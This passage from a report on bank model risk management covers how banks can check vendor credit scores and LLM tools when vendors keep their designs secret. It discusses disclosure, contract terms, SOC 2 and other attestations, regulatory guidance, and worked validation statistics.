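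That guidance largely repeated the 2011 expectations for banks and imposed no duty on vendors. The Federal Reserve could press its banks, and the banks could press their vendors, but a vendor with many other customers could still refuse.

The dispute seems never to have ended in a general settlement. Banks and vendors instead found partial ways round it, product by product.

One option was to buy fewer vendor models. In WatersTechnology's *Coming Soon*, Jon Hill, then head of market and operational risk model validation at Morgan Stanley, advised firms to avoid having to validate vendor models if they could. If they had to buy one, he said, the contract should require the vendor to supply documents proving independent validation. Replacing a vendor's model with an internal one solves the disclosure problem completely, but only for a bank that has the data and can afford the staff. Hill's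 second suggestion is cheaper, but the bank then has to judge someone else's validation.

Another option was for banks to share the work of validation. The Risk Management Association, a bankers' body, launched a consortium of banks and validation firms in May 2020, mainly to cut costs, according to RMA (2020). RMA also offered to identify banks that used the same vendor model and validate it for all of them. A joint validator can examine the theory, documentation and general performance once, which is some of what an official accreditor would have done. A vendor may also be more willing to show its files to one outsider under a confidentiality agreement than to many customers.

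As a compromise, the vendor can protect its formula by redacting documents or by letting the validator study them in a reading room without taking them away. But ProSight's later interviews show that vendors do not always agree even to redaction. A bank can also learn from user groups about faults that other customers have found, though members usually know no more about the formula than the bank does.

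Banks continued to complain about vendors' secrecy. In January 2023, the Federal Reserve began its first climate scenario exercise with the country's largest banks, and Risk.net described their frustration with vendors in *US banks seek to open vendors' black box on green data*. An extract on the news site beSpacific quotes the Federal Reserve's finding that the lack of historical data and vendors' secrecy had "inhibited their ability to independently assess model performance". As with the stress-test models, the banks had few outcomes to test against and could not see the design. Ten years of supervisory pressure had not changed that, even for the customers with the most bargaining power.

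### What banks say they receive

Surveys suggest that documentation was poor throughout this period. The Risk Management Association (RMA) surveyed 58 respondents around 2021. ProSight's *Documentation and Model Deficiency are Top Concerns* reports that 76% had found deficiencies in vendors' statistical test results, 72% in the description of the analytics and 67% in the description of the theory. With 58 answers, the 76% figure could be off by about 11 percentage points even if the respondents were a random sample of banks, which they probably weren't. The RMA (2023) report on its 2022 survey found continuing concern about the transparency of vendors' documentation.

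The association later merged with another to form ProSight, which ran a model risk management survey in 2025. ProSight's *Banks Push for Clarity on Outsourced Models* gives the main results:

- 70% of banks used third parties for model development, implementation or validation.
- 38% of respondents rated their vendors' technical descriptions as moderately good or better.
- Banks with stronger contract language were nearly three times as likely to get useful disclosures.

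ProSight combined the survey answers with remarks from risk managers, but its summary doesn't give the number of respondents, the response rate or the dates. The figures therefore suggest that dissatisfaction is common among ProSight's contacts, but they shouldn't be treated as estimates for all US banks. The 70% also covers more than vendor models, since a bank that builds all its own models and hires a consultant to validate them would count.

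The finding on contracts is the most useful and the easiest to overinterpret. A strong clause may well make a vendor disclose more, but a bank that can negotiate one probably has more bargaining power to begin with and might have received the documents anyway. ProSight would need to compare banks of similar size, buying similar products, to separate the effect of the clause from the effect of bargaining power.

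One manager said that when his bank asked for technical documents, performance data or even a redacted validation report, many vendors came to "a complete stop". Another described a vendor's loan origination model with "a lot of fancy code", whose makers did not understand bank regulation. His team found the flaw and the bank declined to use the model. In this single anecdote, review before purchase worked as intended.

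ProSight's *Proposed Contract Language Fills Gaps in Model Disclosure Standards* points out that software vendors are not under the same supervision as their banking clients and see secrecy as protection from competitors. Vendors of fraud models have a better argument, since a leaked list of warning signs would help criminals avoid detection. Neither reason justifies withholding the dates of the development data or a table of error rates by customer type, because a vendor can disclose both without revealing its formula.

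### What LLM developers disclose

Frontier LLM developers publish more about their products than many sellers of credit or fraud models do, but most of it isn't written to answer a bank validator's questions. When they release a major new model, they usually publish a system card, a long report on the model's abilities, its safety tests and some of its failures. They also publish usage policies that prohibit certain uses of the model.

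The table applies the seven requests to the bank that uses an LLM to summarise loan files. It describes what system cards and related documents typically contain, though the contents vary by developer.

| Request | Does the developer usually answer it? | What the bank still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Partly: usage policies prohibit or restrict certain uses | Any statement that the model is fit for summarising loan files |
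| Development data and dates | Partly: broad types of source and often a cut-off date | The data, and whether they included documents like the bank's |
| Input list | Partly: accepted formats and maximum length | A fixed list, which cannot exist when the input is free text |
| Performance by segment | Rarely in a form a bank can use: scores by subject or language | Error rates by type of loan, document or borrower |
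| Known limits | Often, and in some detail | How often those failures occur in this use |
| Change history | Partly: a new card for a major release | A full account of what changed between versions |
| Validation report | Partly: the developer's own tests, sometimes with outside testers | An independent test of the banking use |

The row on known limits is the strongest. A system card may state that the model invents facts or follows malicious instructions hidden in a document, and most banks get less disclosure than that from scorecard vendors. A validator can turn each stated limit into a test, for example by hiding an instruction in a borrower's bank statement. She can't learn from the card how often the model will leave out a second mortgage, because the developer has never seen the bank's files or prompts.

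Information about training data is the hardest to get from vendors. In *Managing AI models' opacity and risk management challenges*, Manoles (2026) writes that the original training data, architecture and parameters remain proprietary, and that a developer might update a model without notice. He markets risk and fraud products for Thomson Reuters, so he has an interest in banks finding the problem hard, but other research supports his point about data. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers' openness each year, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found companies most opaque about training data, training compute and what happens once people use the models. The risk of unannounced updates depends on what the bank buys, because some developers sell dated versions that they promise not to change until they retire them.

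European law fills some of the gaps. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give firms building on them documentation that includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, and input and output formats, as well as the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected them. The EU's code of practice for these developers includes a standard form that separates what goes to downstream firms from what only regulators may request. Developers can still protect trade secrets. The form gives a validator more information about connecting the model to the bank's systems and a little more about its data, but none about its accuracy on loan files.

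Many banks will never deal with the LLM's developer because they buy a finished product, such as a customer service assistant, from a software firm that rents the model. The bank should then ask which model and version the product uses, and get the software firm to pass on what it receives from the developer. Otherwise the validator may read the wrong system card.

### Contract terms

If a vendor will not disclose a model's design, the bank can still use the contract to secure the conditions for testing it. *Mind the Model Gaps* reports clauses that ProSight's consortium of validators has drafted for banks. The first entitles the bank to enough information to judge whether a model suits its risk profile. Others cover a warranty of professional standards, approval of offshore work and "pass-through rights", which give the bank the same guarantees that subcontractors gave the vendor. Pass-through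 rights matter most for products built on a rented LLM, because the bank has no contract with the LLM's developer.

Five further terms bear directly on validation.

Under ProSight's framework, banks should make sure that vendors give notice of changes and explain the reasons for them. Notice of every change may be useless, though. One respondent to the 2025 survey warned that a machine learning model may change several times in one day. A workable contract clause defines which changes are material, and requires the vendor to give notice before those take effect and to give the bank a log of the others.

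The bank needs the right to keep using the model version it tested until it has tested the next one. If retesting takes eight weeks and the vendor gives thirty days' notice before retiring a version, the bank must either use an untested model or switch the product off.

**Permission to test and to share results inside the bank.** Software licences often prohibit reverse engineering, and a vendor could argue that submitting 20,000 altered applications counts as reverse engineering. The contract should expressly permit validation testing. It should also let the validator share the results with the bank's committees, auditors, outside consultants and examiners, so that her findings can influence how the model is used.

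**Notice of incidents.** Vendors tend to think of incidents as outages and data breaches, so the definition should include materially wrong outputs too, such as a fraud model approving everything for six hours. It should also cover faults that the vendor discovers through another customer.

**Access for supervisors.** In its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement with Core Service Providers* (2025), the OCC reminded providers that it has the power to examine some of their services. A contract clause cannot extend that power, but it can require the vendor to answer an examiner's questions and allow the bank to give the examiner documents it holds in confidence.

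### Who gets these terms

Nobody appears to have published figures on which contract clauses banks of each size obtain. Nondisclosure agreements may be one reason. Community banks told the OCC that these agreements make it harder to get information about core providers' prices, services and contract terms. A small bank may therefore not know what a larger one got from the same vendor.

The limited evidence points to a large gap. In *Mind the Model Gaps*, ProSight writes that smaller institutions rely more on vendors and have less power to demand disclosure, and that a vendor with a dominant product often brings a standard contract written to protect itself across many industries. A risk executive quoted with the 2025 survey said there was normally a middle ground, but that a vendor with the "lion's share of the market" may refuse. His remark suggests that the vendor's market position matters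 as well as the bank's size. So does the stress-test dispute, in which vendors turned away banks that were among the largest in the country.

Core service providers run the software behind a bank's accounts and payments. The OCC cites a survey in which the three largest served more than 70% of US depository institutions in 2022, and the largest alone served 42%. Banks complained to the OCC about long contracts, costly exits and bundles of services they did not need. A bank that gets its fraud model in such a bundle can hardly threaten to switch vendors for that one product.

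The OCC asked whether it should share information about providers with community banks, or set up a public database of banks' experiences with them. Either could help small banks, which each negotiate alone and with little information. Supervisors could go further and share what examiners learn about a vendor's model, but that would raise the confidentiality questions that the OCC also asked respondents about.

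Until something of the kind exists, a small bank should probably give priority to securing notice of material changes and permission to test. Both are easy for the vendor to grant and reveal none of its method, and without them the bank can't make much use of substitutes for the missing documents. If the vendor refuses even those, the bank can still limit the product to decisions that staff check against the original records, or decline to buy it. ProSight's framework says the bank should be ready to decline because, although it can sue the vendor after a catastrophic error, clients and regulators "will come after the bank, not the vendor."

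## What SOC 2 reports and other attestations show

When a bank asks how well a model works, the vendor often sends a SOC 2 report. The report is useful evidence that the vendor protects data and controls changes to its systems, but it can't replace a test of the model.

An LLM could leave the second mortgage out of one loan summary in 20 even if its vendor encrypts every file, approves every software change and keeps the service running all year. The vendor's SOC 2 auditor would have no exceptions to report.

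### How an accountant produces the report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) defines a family of reports called SOC, short for System and Organization Controls. The numbers indicate subjects rather than grades, so a SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting, while a SOC 2 report covers security and up to four other categories.

The vendor's managers describe the system, including its software, staff, data and commitments to customers. They also sign an assertion that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. The auditor then gives an opinion on the description and the controls.

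The AICPA's criteria set goals, and the vendor picks the controls to meet them. For example, one criterion requires the vendor to authorise, test and approve changes. One vendor may have two engineers approve each change, while another relies on a manager's weekly sign-off.

The vendor also picks the categories. Security is the usual minimum, and the other four are optional.

| Category | What the auditor examines | Example for an LLM that summarises loan files |
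|---|---|---|
| Security | Protection against unauthorised access and damage | Whether only approved staff can reach the servers |
| Availability | Whether customers can use the system as promised | Whether the vendor tests its backups |
| Processing integrity | Whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised | Whether every file produces a summary that reaches the right bank |
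| Confidentiality | Protection of information that the vendor has agreed to keep confidential | Whether the vendor deletes loan files on schedule |
| Privacy | How the vendor collects, uses, keeps and discards personal information | Whether the vendor uses borrowers' details only as its privacy notice allows |

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A bank should ask for a Type 2 report, because a vendor can have a sensible approval rule on the date of a Type 1 report and later ignore it.

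Auditors test many controls on a sample. Suppose a vendor made 400 software changes in a year, 20 of them without approval, and the auditor examines 25 at random. There is about a 27% chance that all 25 were approved. A clean result is therefore decent evidence that a control usually works, but a sample can easily miss occasional failures.

The auditor lists any failures as exceptions, such as two sampled changes with no record of approval. A few exceptions may not alter the overall opinion, so a bank that reads only the opinion can miss them. If the failures are serious enough, the auditor qualifies the opinion or gives an adverse one. When a salesperson says a product is "SOC 2 certified", the bank still needs to ask what type of report the vendor has, which categories and period it covers, and what exceptions the auditor found.

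Vendors often exclude subcontractors from the report, which auditors call the carve-out method. A software firm might sell a loan summariser that runs on another company's LLM, which runs on a cloud company's servers. If the firm's report carves out both suppliers, the auditor has tested how the firm oversees them but not the suppliers' own controls. The bank may therefore need a report from each of the three companies to check the controls that apply to a loan file.

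The report also lists controls that the vendor assumes its customers will operate. For example, the vendor may expect the bank to close the accounts of staff who leave. If the bank doesn't, the auditor's favourable opinion offers little protection against a former employee who can still log in.

### Processing integrity and accuracy

Of the five categories, processing integrity comes closest to model accuracy. The AICPA defines it as processing that is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized to meet the entity's objectives". The criteria cover the specifications the vendor gives customers, its controls over inputs and processing, the delivery of outputs and the storage of data.

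The "entity" is the vendor, so the auditor measures accuracy against the vendor's objectives. For a payroll system, this is close to what the customer wants to know, because the specification defines how to calculate the tax and anyone can check whether the system follows it.

A credit score, however, can be processed accurately and still predict defaults poorly. The system can read a credit file correctly, apply the formula without error and return a score of 598 to the right bank within a second, even if borrowers with that score default twice as often as the bank expects. The auditor's check that the vendor ran its formula correctly doesn't establish whether the formula predicts well, which the bank needs to know.

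The gap is wider for an LLM, because no specification defines the correct summary of a loan file. The vendor can show that the whole file reached the model and the whole answer came back, but the answer may still omit an $80,000 second mortgage listed in the file.

A vendor could provide much better evidence than an ordinary SOC 2 report by promising customers a particular level of accuracy and having an auditor examine the controls meant to keep that promise. For example, it could promise that its product extracts income from bank statements correctly at least 99% of the time, and the auditor could examine a monthly test on 2,000 statements. But the vendor would still choose the statements, and they might all come from salaried customers of large banks. A lender whose customers are mostly self-employed would then learn little about the product's error rate on their statements.

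### What LLM developers' reports cover

Leading LLM developers have SOC 2 reports, which business customers can usually request through an online trust page. OpenAI has described its Type 2 report as covering security, availability, confidentiality and privacy for its API and its business versions of ChatGPT, but did not list processing integrity. Anthropic also offers a Type 2 report, and announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001.

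ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in December 2023, for how an organisation manages AI. To certify an organisation, an outside body checks that it has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems and corrects problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. The standard is more relevant to model risk than SOC 2, but it certifies the management system, not the output of any model. A developer can carefully assess the risk that its model gives false answers, decide to accept that risk and still keep its certificate.

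A bank should check that the report covers the product it uses. A report on a developer's business products doesn't cover an employee who pastes a loan file into a personal account. If the bank rents the model through a cloud company, it may need that company's report instead. The categories a report covers can also change from year to year, so the validator should read the scope in the report itself rather than rely on a website badge.

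### What each kind of evidence can answer

The table lists ten questions a bank might ask about the loan summariser. "Developer's evaluation" refers to the tests the developer publishes about its own model.

| Question | SOC 2 Type 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Developer's evaluation | Bank's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor encrypt our data? | Yes, if the auditor tested that control | Not directly | No | Partly: the bank can check its own connection |
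| Can only approved staff read it? | Yes, on a sample | Not directly | No | No |
| Does someone approve changes? | Yes, on a sample | Partly: a process exists | No | No |
| Does the service stay up as promised? | Yes, if availability is in scope | No | No | Partly: the bank can log outages |
| Does the developer assess harms before release? | Rarely | Yes, as a process | Partly: it gives some results | No |
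| Can the model do this kind of task at all? | No | No | Yes, if the developer tested a similar task | Yes |
| Is the answer correct? | No | No | Partly: an average on the developer's questions | Yes, where the bank knows the right answer |
| Is it correct for our customers? | No | No | No | Yes, with enough cases |
| Do our staff catch its errors? | No | No | No | Yes, by planting errors |
| Did its behaviour change last week? | No | No | No | Yes, if the bank reruns the same cases |

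To find out whether an engineer at the vendor has been reading its customers' bank statements, a bank needs an auditor who has been inside the firm, because testing the model won't reveal this. An audit of the vendor's controls won't show how often the bank's own loan officers notice a missing mortgage, so the bank needs both audits and its own tests for a product that handles sensitive data and influences lending.

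It is easy to confuse whether a vendor approved a change with whether the change altered the model's behaviour. A vendor may follow its approval process when it replaces one version of an LLM with another, and the new version may be better on average but worse at reading scanned tax returns. The auditor would record a properly approved change, and the bank would discover the problem only by testing the new version on scanned returns.

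SOC 2 reports are also out of date by the time a bank reads them. If a report covers the year to 30 September 2026 and a validator opens it the following March, the auditor has examined nothing from the five months in between. Vendors often write a "bridge letter" to cover this gap, stating that their controls haven't materially changed, but the auditor doesn't check it.

### What supervisors have said

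The OCC addressed these reports most directly in *Third-Party Relationships* (2020), a set of answers to banks' questions. It allowed banks to use SOC reports and certificates of compliance with international standards when checking a vendor. Whoever read them needed enough expertise to judge whether they covered the relevant risks, and the bank had to consider whether it needed a further audit.

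In a separate answer on purchased models, the OCC told banks to investigate both "the third-party relationship and … the model itself". A SOC 2 report mostly helps with the first. For the second, the OCC expected banks to review whether each model worked as intended and to compare its output periodically with their own outcomes. It also repeated its warning against accepting vendors' validation reports without question. A SOC 2 report covers vendor controls such as passwords and backups, so it is weaker evidence about the model than a validation report.

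The OCC's answer on whether banks could "rely on" a SOC report was about SOC 1. The OCC said a SOC 1 Type 2 report could help show whether a vendor oversees its subcontractors. A vendor that cites this answer as approval for using SOC 2 in place of model validation is misreading it.

Supervisors produce their own reports on some technology vendors. The OCC explained that a bank can request one only if it had a contract with the vendor at the time of the examination, so the reports don't help a bank choosing a new vendor. They also focus on the services and on key technology and operational controls, so they leave much the same gap as a SOC 2 report.

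The three banking agencies rescinded these answers in June 2023 through the Federal Register's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), which adopted some of their ideas. The agencies kept the principle that using an outside firm doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility for what the firm does. Some commenters had asked for a "safe harbor" for small banks without the resources to vet vendors thoroughly. The agencies replied that the guidance was relevant to every bank and that each could adapt it to its size and risks.

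On 11 September 2026 the agencies, now joined by the NCUA, proposed to replace the 2023 guidance. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a shorter text that drops the current lists of factors to consider in contracts and monitoring. Examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk and wouldn't act merely because the bank had departed from the guidance. The bank would remain liable for regulated activities that a vendor carries out for it.

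The proposal would give banks more room to use shared evidence. According to Morrison Foerster, banks could take part in a consortium or a standard-setting organisation, or consider the results of work by consultants, auditors or law firms. That would support using a SOC 2 report as one piece of evidence, but the firm's account does not suggest that an auditor's report would be enough on its own.

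The agencies' proposed definition of a higher-risk relationship fits models badly. It covers relationships whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or materially harm the bank's finances, which works well for a payment processor that goes offline. But an LLM that omits debts from loan summaries might never go offline, and someone reading the definition literally could rate the relationship as low-risk even while the errors caused losses. A bank can avoid this by counting wrong output as a kind of disruption.

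The agencies have not yet made a final decision. On 13 November, they extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance still applies in early December 2026 because the agencies plan to rescind it only when they finalise the new text.

### The case for relying on attestations

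The best argument for attestations is that they reduce the effort banks waste asking the same vendors the same questions. If 500 banks each spend 30 hours reviewing one vendor's security, the reviews take 15,000 hours in total. One careful assessor could probably learn more in 500 hours, because the vendor would have reason to give a single visitor better access.

Four trade groups made this argument in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (May 2026). They proposed a "common app", a standard set of information about each vendor that supervisors would accept as basic due diligence, so that banks could concentrate on questions specific to their own use of the product. The groups represent banks and financial technology firms, which would save money under the proposal, but the duplication they describe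 is real. In 2020, the OCC had encouraged shared questionnaires for the same reason but warned that they might not suffice for a critical activity.

The groups also think supervisors shouldn't criticise a bank for failing to get information that no vendor will sell it. They want banks to be able to report vendors that refuse reasonable requests, so that supervisors can see patterns and perhaps examine the worst offenders. Such reports might do more for model validation than a common app. A single bank probably can't get a dominant LLM developer to explain its error rates, but the developer might respond to a supervisor that has received complaints from 200 banks.

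Small banks have the most to gain from independent reports, because a bank with three people in its risk department may otherwise have no real review. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that community banks depend on vendors to keep up with AI and that their executives want regulatory standards for the added risk. According to *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026), regulators acknowledged in September that core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' due diligence.

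There is also a statistical argument for attestations, and it applies to model behaviour as well as security. A bank with 60 self-employed borrowers can't reliably tell a 4% default rate from a 9% one, but an assessor with data from 100 such banks could. A certificate based on that pooled test would give the small bank information it couldn't get from its own data. SOC 2 reports don't contain such a test, but a better attestation could.

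### The FDIC's planned standards body

In 2006 the Basel Committee's subgroup rejected the idea of accrediting vendors' products. The FDIC is now working on a voluntary version. In August, *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026) reported that the agency was in early talks with bank trade groups about certifying technology vendors. The FDIC is expected to provide the initial funding, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026).

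*Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a draft term sheet dated 21 July, proposes an organisation, BISDO, that would write standards or adopt existing ones. Independent assessors would examine vendors against these standards, and a related programme called RAMP would issue certificates and list them in a registry. Participation would be voluntary for banks and vendors, and a bank could still use an uncertified vendor.

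The plan could cover more of a model's behaviour than SOC 2 does. A certificate could apply to a single product, such as a model. Besides reviewing documents, assessors could use technical validation and software testing, with help from specialist testing firms or university laboratories. Each certificate should state its scope, standard, assessment date, renewal cycle and limitations.

Under the draft, examiners would also accept a certificate as due diligence for taking on a vendor, and wouldn't penalise a bank for choosing that vendor. But the certificate wouldn't protect the bank from criticism of how it managed the vendor afterwards. If a certified loan summariser began omitting debts, an examiner couldn't fault the bank for buying it, but could fault the bank for failing to notice the omissions for a year.

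This division is sensible for an ordinary service but risky for a model, because a bank might treat the protected purchase as permission to skip validation before first use. BISDO could prevent this by stating on each certificate whether the assessor tested the product's output and, if so, for what use.

Undecided questions include who would pay, how independent the assessors must be and which product changes would trigger a new assessment. The answer to the last will largely determine whether a certificate for an LLM is meaningful. Clark Hill also questions whether the organisation would have the expertise to certify new technology, and whether a voluntary certificate would become compulsory in practice. By late August, the Federal Reserve hadn't indicated whether it would join.

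By late November, the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council had launched as a voluntary organisation that aims to streamline assessments of technology vendors (Jaeger, 2026, *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology*). Its purpose closely matches BISDO's, so it may be the same project under another name, but this is unconfirmed.

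### The case against relying on them

The main objection to both SOC 2 reports and shared certificates is their limited scope. Mittal (2026), in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, supports the FDIC's plan but argues that it can't account for risks specific to one partnership. For a model, those risks can come from the bank's prompts, its customers and how much its staff trust the output.

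The trade groups themselves observe, in the Consumer Bankers Association's report, that vendors update AI models continuously and that these models "resist the kind of static validation that works for more deterministic systems". They conclude that banks should put more effort into continuous monitoring and into "circuit breakers", which detect a failure and switch to another system. The same reasoning weakens the case for certificates, which record what an assessor saw in the past. A common app would save the most work on facts that change slowly, such as who owns the vendor, and the least on how its model behaves.

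The vendor also hires and pays the auditor and can choose another one next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient, although accountants who sign false reports can lose their licences or face lawsuits. Auditors of companies' accounts, which banks rely on every day, have the same incentive, but those accounts are public and have many critical readers. SOC 2 reports are usually confidential, and many customers look only for a clean opinion, so poor work is less likely to come to light.

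One remedy is a pooled audit, in which banks that use the same company for similar services pay for the audit together. The OCC's 2020 FAQs allowed banks to rely on these audits. Because the banks pay, they can choose the auditor and the questions, and they could include a test of the model's output if the vendor agrees.

Concern about report quality grew in March 2026, when TechCrunch reported allegations against Delve, a startup whose software helps companies prepare for compliance audits. An anonymous author on Substack accused Delve of producing fake evidence and of writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that simply approved them. Delve denied the allegations and said that it provides an automation platform and that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports.

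The allegations came from an anonymous critic and don't show how common bad reports are, but they describe a weakness that a bank should take seriously whatever happened at Delve. Software can now collect the evidence, draft the system description and introduce the vendor to an auditor. This makes honest audits cheaper, but it also makes careless audits easier to produce. A bank that receives only the finished PDF may be unable to tell which kind it has.

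The bank can check a SOC 2 report with little effort. It can confirm that the audit firm is licensed and has passed the accounting profession's peer review. It can compare the system description with the product it is buying, since a generic description suggests that nobody looked closely. It can also ask the auditor how many items were sampled to test an important control. If a vendor has 600 staff and releases software daily, but its report describes tests vaguely and gives no details of its systems, the bank should ask for more information.

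### What an attestation of behaviour would need

To replace part of a bank's testing, an attestation would have to cover the model's answers. It would need at least five things that SOC 2 reports don't normally contain.

| Element | Example for the loan summariser | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated use | Summarising US car loan files in English, up to 60 pages long | The bank applies the result to farm loans or scanned documents |
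| A test set | 1,200 files that the assessor chose and the vendor has never seen | The vendor tunes the product to the test |
| An error threshold | The product omits a recorded debt from fewer than 1% of files | "Passed" has no clear meaning |
| A named version | The exact model, prompt and settings | The bank uses something the assessor never tested |
| An expiry date | Six months, or the next change to any component if sooner | The bank relies on an old result |

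The threshold determines how much testing the assessor has to do. If the assessor finds no omissions in 300 randomly chosen files, they can be about 95% confident that the true omission rate is below 1%. To support a claim that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 files without an omission. Someone also has to read those files and record the correct answers, so a shared test makes economic sense.

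Such an attestation would work best for a finished product that many banks use in the same way. If 300 banks buy the same loan summariser with fixed prompts, they could all learn from one test how it performs on typical files. Each bank would still need to check its own cases, but fewer of them. The test would be much less useful for an LLM that each bank sets up with its own prompts and documents, because the assessor would have no shared configuration to test.

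Several schemes attempt part of this. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades named language models on their responses to thousands of prompts, many of them hidden from developers. It has a test set, thresholds and versions, but it measures how often a model gives harmful responses, not whether the model reads a loan file correctly.

AIUC-1, a 2025 standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines an audit of a vendor's controls with repeated technical tests of its AI agent, including tests for false answers. The company also arranges insurance for certified products, which could make the certificate more credible because an insurer loses money if a product fails. However, the company also earns money by attracting vendors to the scheme. A bank would still need to check whether the tests resembled its own use of the agent.

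Singapore has come closest to testing particular uses. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired specialist testers with organisations using generative AI, so the testers could examine complete applications in context. The pilot produced lessons on how to test, but no certificates that another bank could rely on.

BISDO's draft requires a scope and an assessment date but doesn't specify a test set or an error threshold. Its standards aren't written yet, so the organisation could add both for products such as loan summarisers. Until some scheme specifies both for the product a bank is buying, the bank can use a SOC 2 report to shorten its security review but must get evidence about the model's errors elsewhere.

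## Validating a purchased credit score

A bank can test a credit score without seeing the formula because each borrower gets a single number, which the bank can compare with whether the borrower later repays. The ranking works if borrowers with low scores default more often than those with high scores.

The OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin in April, but a validator can still use the appendix as an unusually detailed manual for validating a purchased score. In it, the OCC treated the vendor's recommended checks as the minimum. It considered the match between the development data and the bank's own customers particularly important for bureau scores, which vendors develop using data on many people outside the bank's customer base.

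Regulation B, the binding rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), lets a lender score applicants' age only if its system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Under the official commentary quoted in BankersOnline's *Risk Based Pricing Model*, a system built on several lenders' data can qualify, but the lender must validate it on its own data when they become available.

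### Setting up the test

The validator first needs archived scores, which are the scores borrowers had before the bank lent to them. A borrower who stopped paying in 2025 has a low score in 2026 because he stopped paying, so a test on current scores would make almost any product look more predictive than it is. If the bank is moving to a new version of a score, it has to ask the credit bureau to calculate that version from old credit files, with nothing added after the application date.

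She then sets the definition of default before looking at any results. A common choice is 90 days or more past due within 18 or 24 months, but the details greatly change the default rate. In the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), 28% of people went bad on at least one account over 18 months. When the staff instead counted individual new accounts, and left out types that tend to appear in credit files only after a problem, the figure was 3.4%. That exclusion removed about 10% of the new accounts but more than half of the bad ones.

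Every loan in the test also needs a full observation period. With a 24-month period, a validator working in December 2026 can use loans made up to December 2024. If she includes newer ones, she will count as good some borrowers who haven't had time to default. The OCC warned that for some products, such as certain small business loans, even a large lender may need several quarters or years to collect enough bad loans for a test.

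### Ranking

Suppose the car lender has 10,000 loans with full histories, and 400 of the borrowers defaulted. The validator sorts the loans by archived score and divides them into five equal bands.

| Score band | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Defaulters in this band or lower | Repayers in this band or lower | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 2,000 | 220 | 11.00% | 55.0% | 18.5% | 36.5 |
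| 2 | 2,000 | 100 | 5.00% | 80.0% | 38.3% | 41.7 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 91.3% | 58.7% | 32.6 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 25 | 1.25% | 97.5% | 79.3% | 18.2 |
| 5 (highest) | 2,000 | 10 | 0.50% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |

The default rate falls at every step, so the score puts the bands in the right order. To measure how well it separates the borrowers, validators often use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (KS), which is the widest gap between the two cumulative columns:

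KS = the largest value of B(s) − G(s) across all scores s

B(s) is the share of defaulters who score s or lower, and G(s) is the share of repayers who do. Here the KS is 80.0 − 38.3, or about 42 points. If the bank had refused everyone in the bottom two bands, it would have avoided 80% of the defaults and lost 38% of the repayers.

The KS describes the score at a single point. The area under the curve (AUC) covers the whole range. It is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting as half:

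AUC = P(repayer scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores tie)

To calculate it, the validator multiplies the defaulters in each band by the repayers in all higher bands plus half the repayers in the same band. For the lowest band this is 220 × (7,820 + 890) = 1,916,200. The five bands add up to 2,910,000, out of 400 × 9,600 = 3,840,000 possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.76. A useless score would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The Gini coefficient puts the same result on a scale where a useless score gets 0:

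Gini = 2 × AUC − 1, or about 0.52

Grouping borrowers into bands treats different scores as ties, so a calculation from individual scores usually gives a slightly higher AUC.

With 400 defaults, the margin of error on this AUC is about 0.03 either way. A bank with 1,000 loans and 40 defaults would have a margin of about 0.09, so the score's AUC on its loans could plausibly be between 0.67 and 0.85. The bank could tell that the score beats chance, but probably not whether a rival product is better.

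### Calibration

A score can rank borrowers correctly even if the default rates it implies are wrong. Calibration is the match between expected and actual default rates. Suppose the vendor's documents imply default rates of 8%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5% for the five bands. The bank would then have expected 310 defaults, but it had 400. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 35. If each default costs $6,000, the bank has lost $540,000 more than it planned.

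The ranking statistics would not show this. If twice as many borrowers had defaulted in every band, the KS would be 43 and the AUC 0.77, both slightly better than before, even though the bank's losses had doubled.

In a similar example from 1997, the OCC described a lender that once had 60 good accounts for each bad one at a score of 200 and now has 30, with the odds worsening in parallel at higher scores. Developers often assert that such a score is still valid because it still ranks risk. The OCC accepted this but noted that the borrowers' overall performance may have declined. It was more worried about a score whose odds no longer improve as steeply from low scores to high ones, because that score is becoming less effective at separating good borrowers from bad.

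A bank that can't see the score's formula can still correct poor calibration by replacing the vendor's expected default rates with its own and moving the cut-off. If the score ranks borrowers poorly, the bank must add other information to the decision or buy a different score, because it can't fix the ranking without the vendor. The OCC also suggested tightening other terms for some groups of borrowers, such as the limit on debt relative to income. It allowed a bank to do nothing if there was good evidence that the change was small and temporary.

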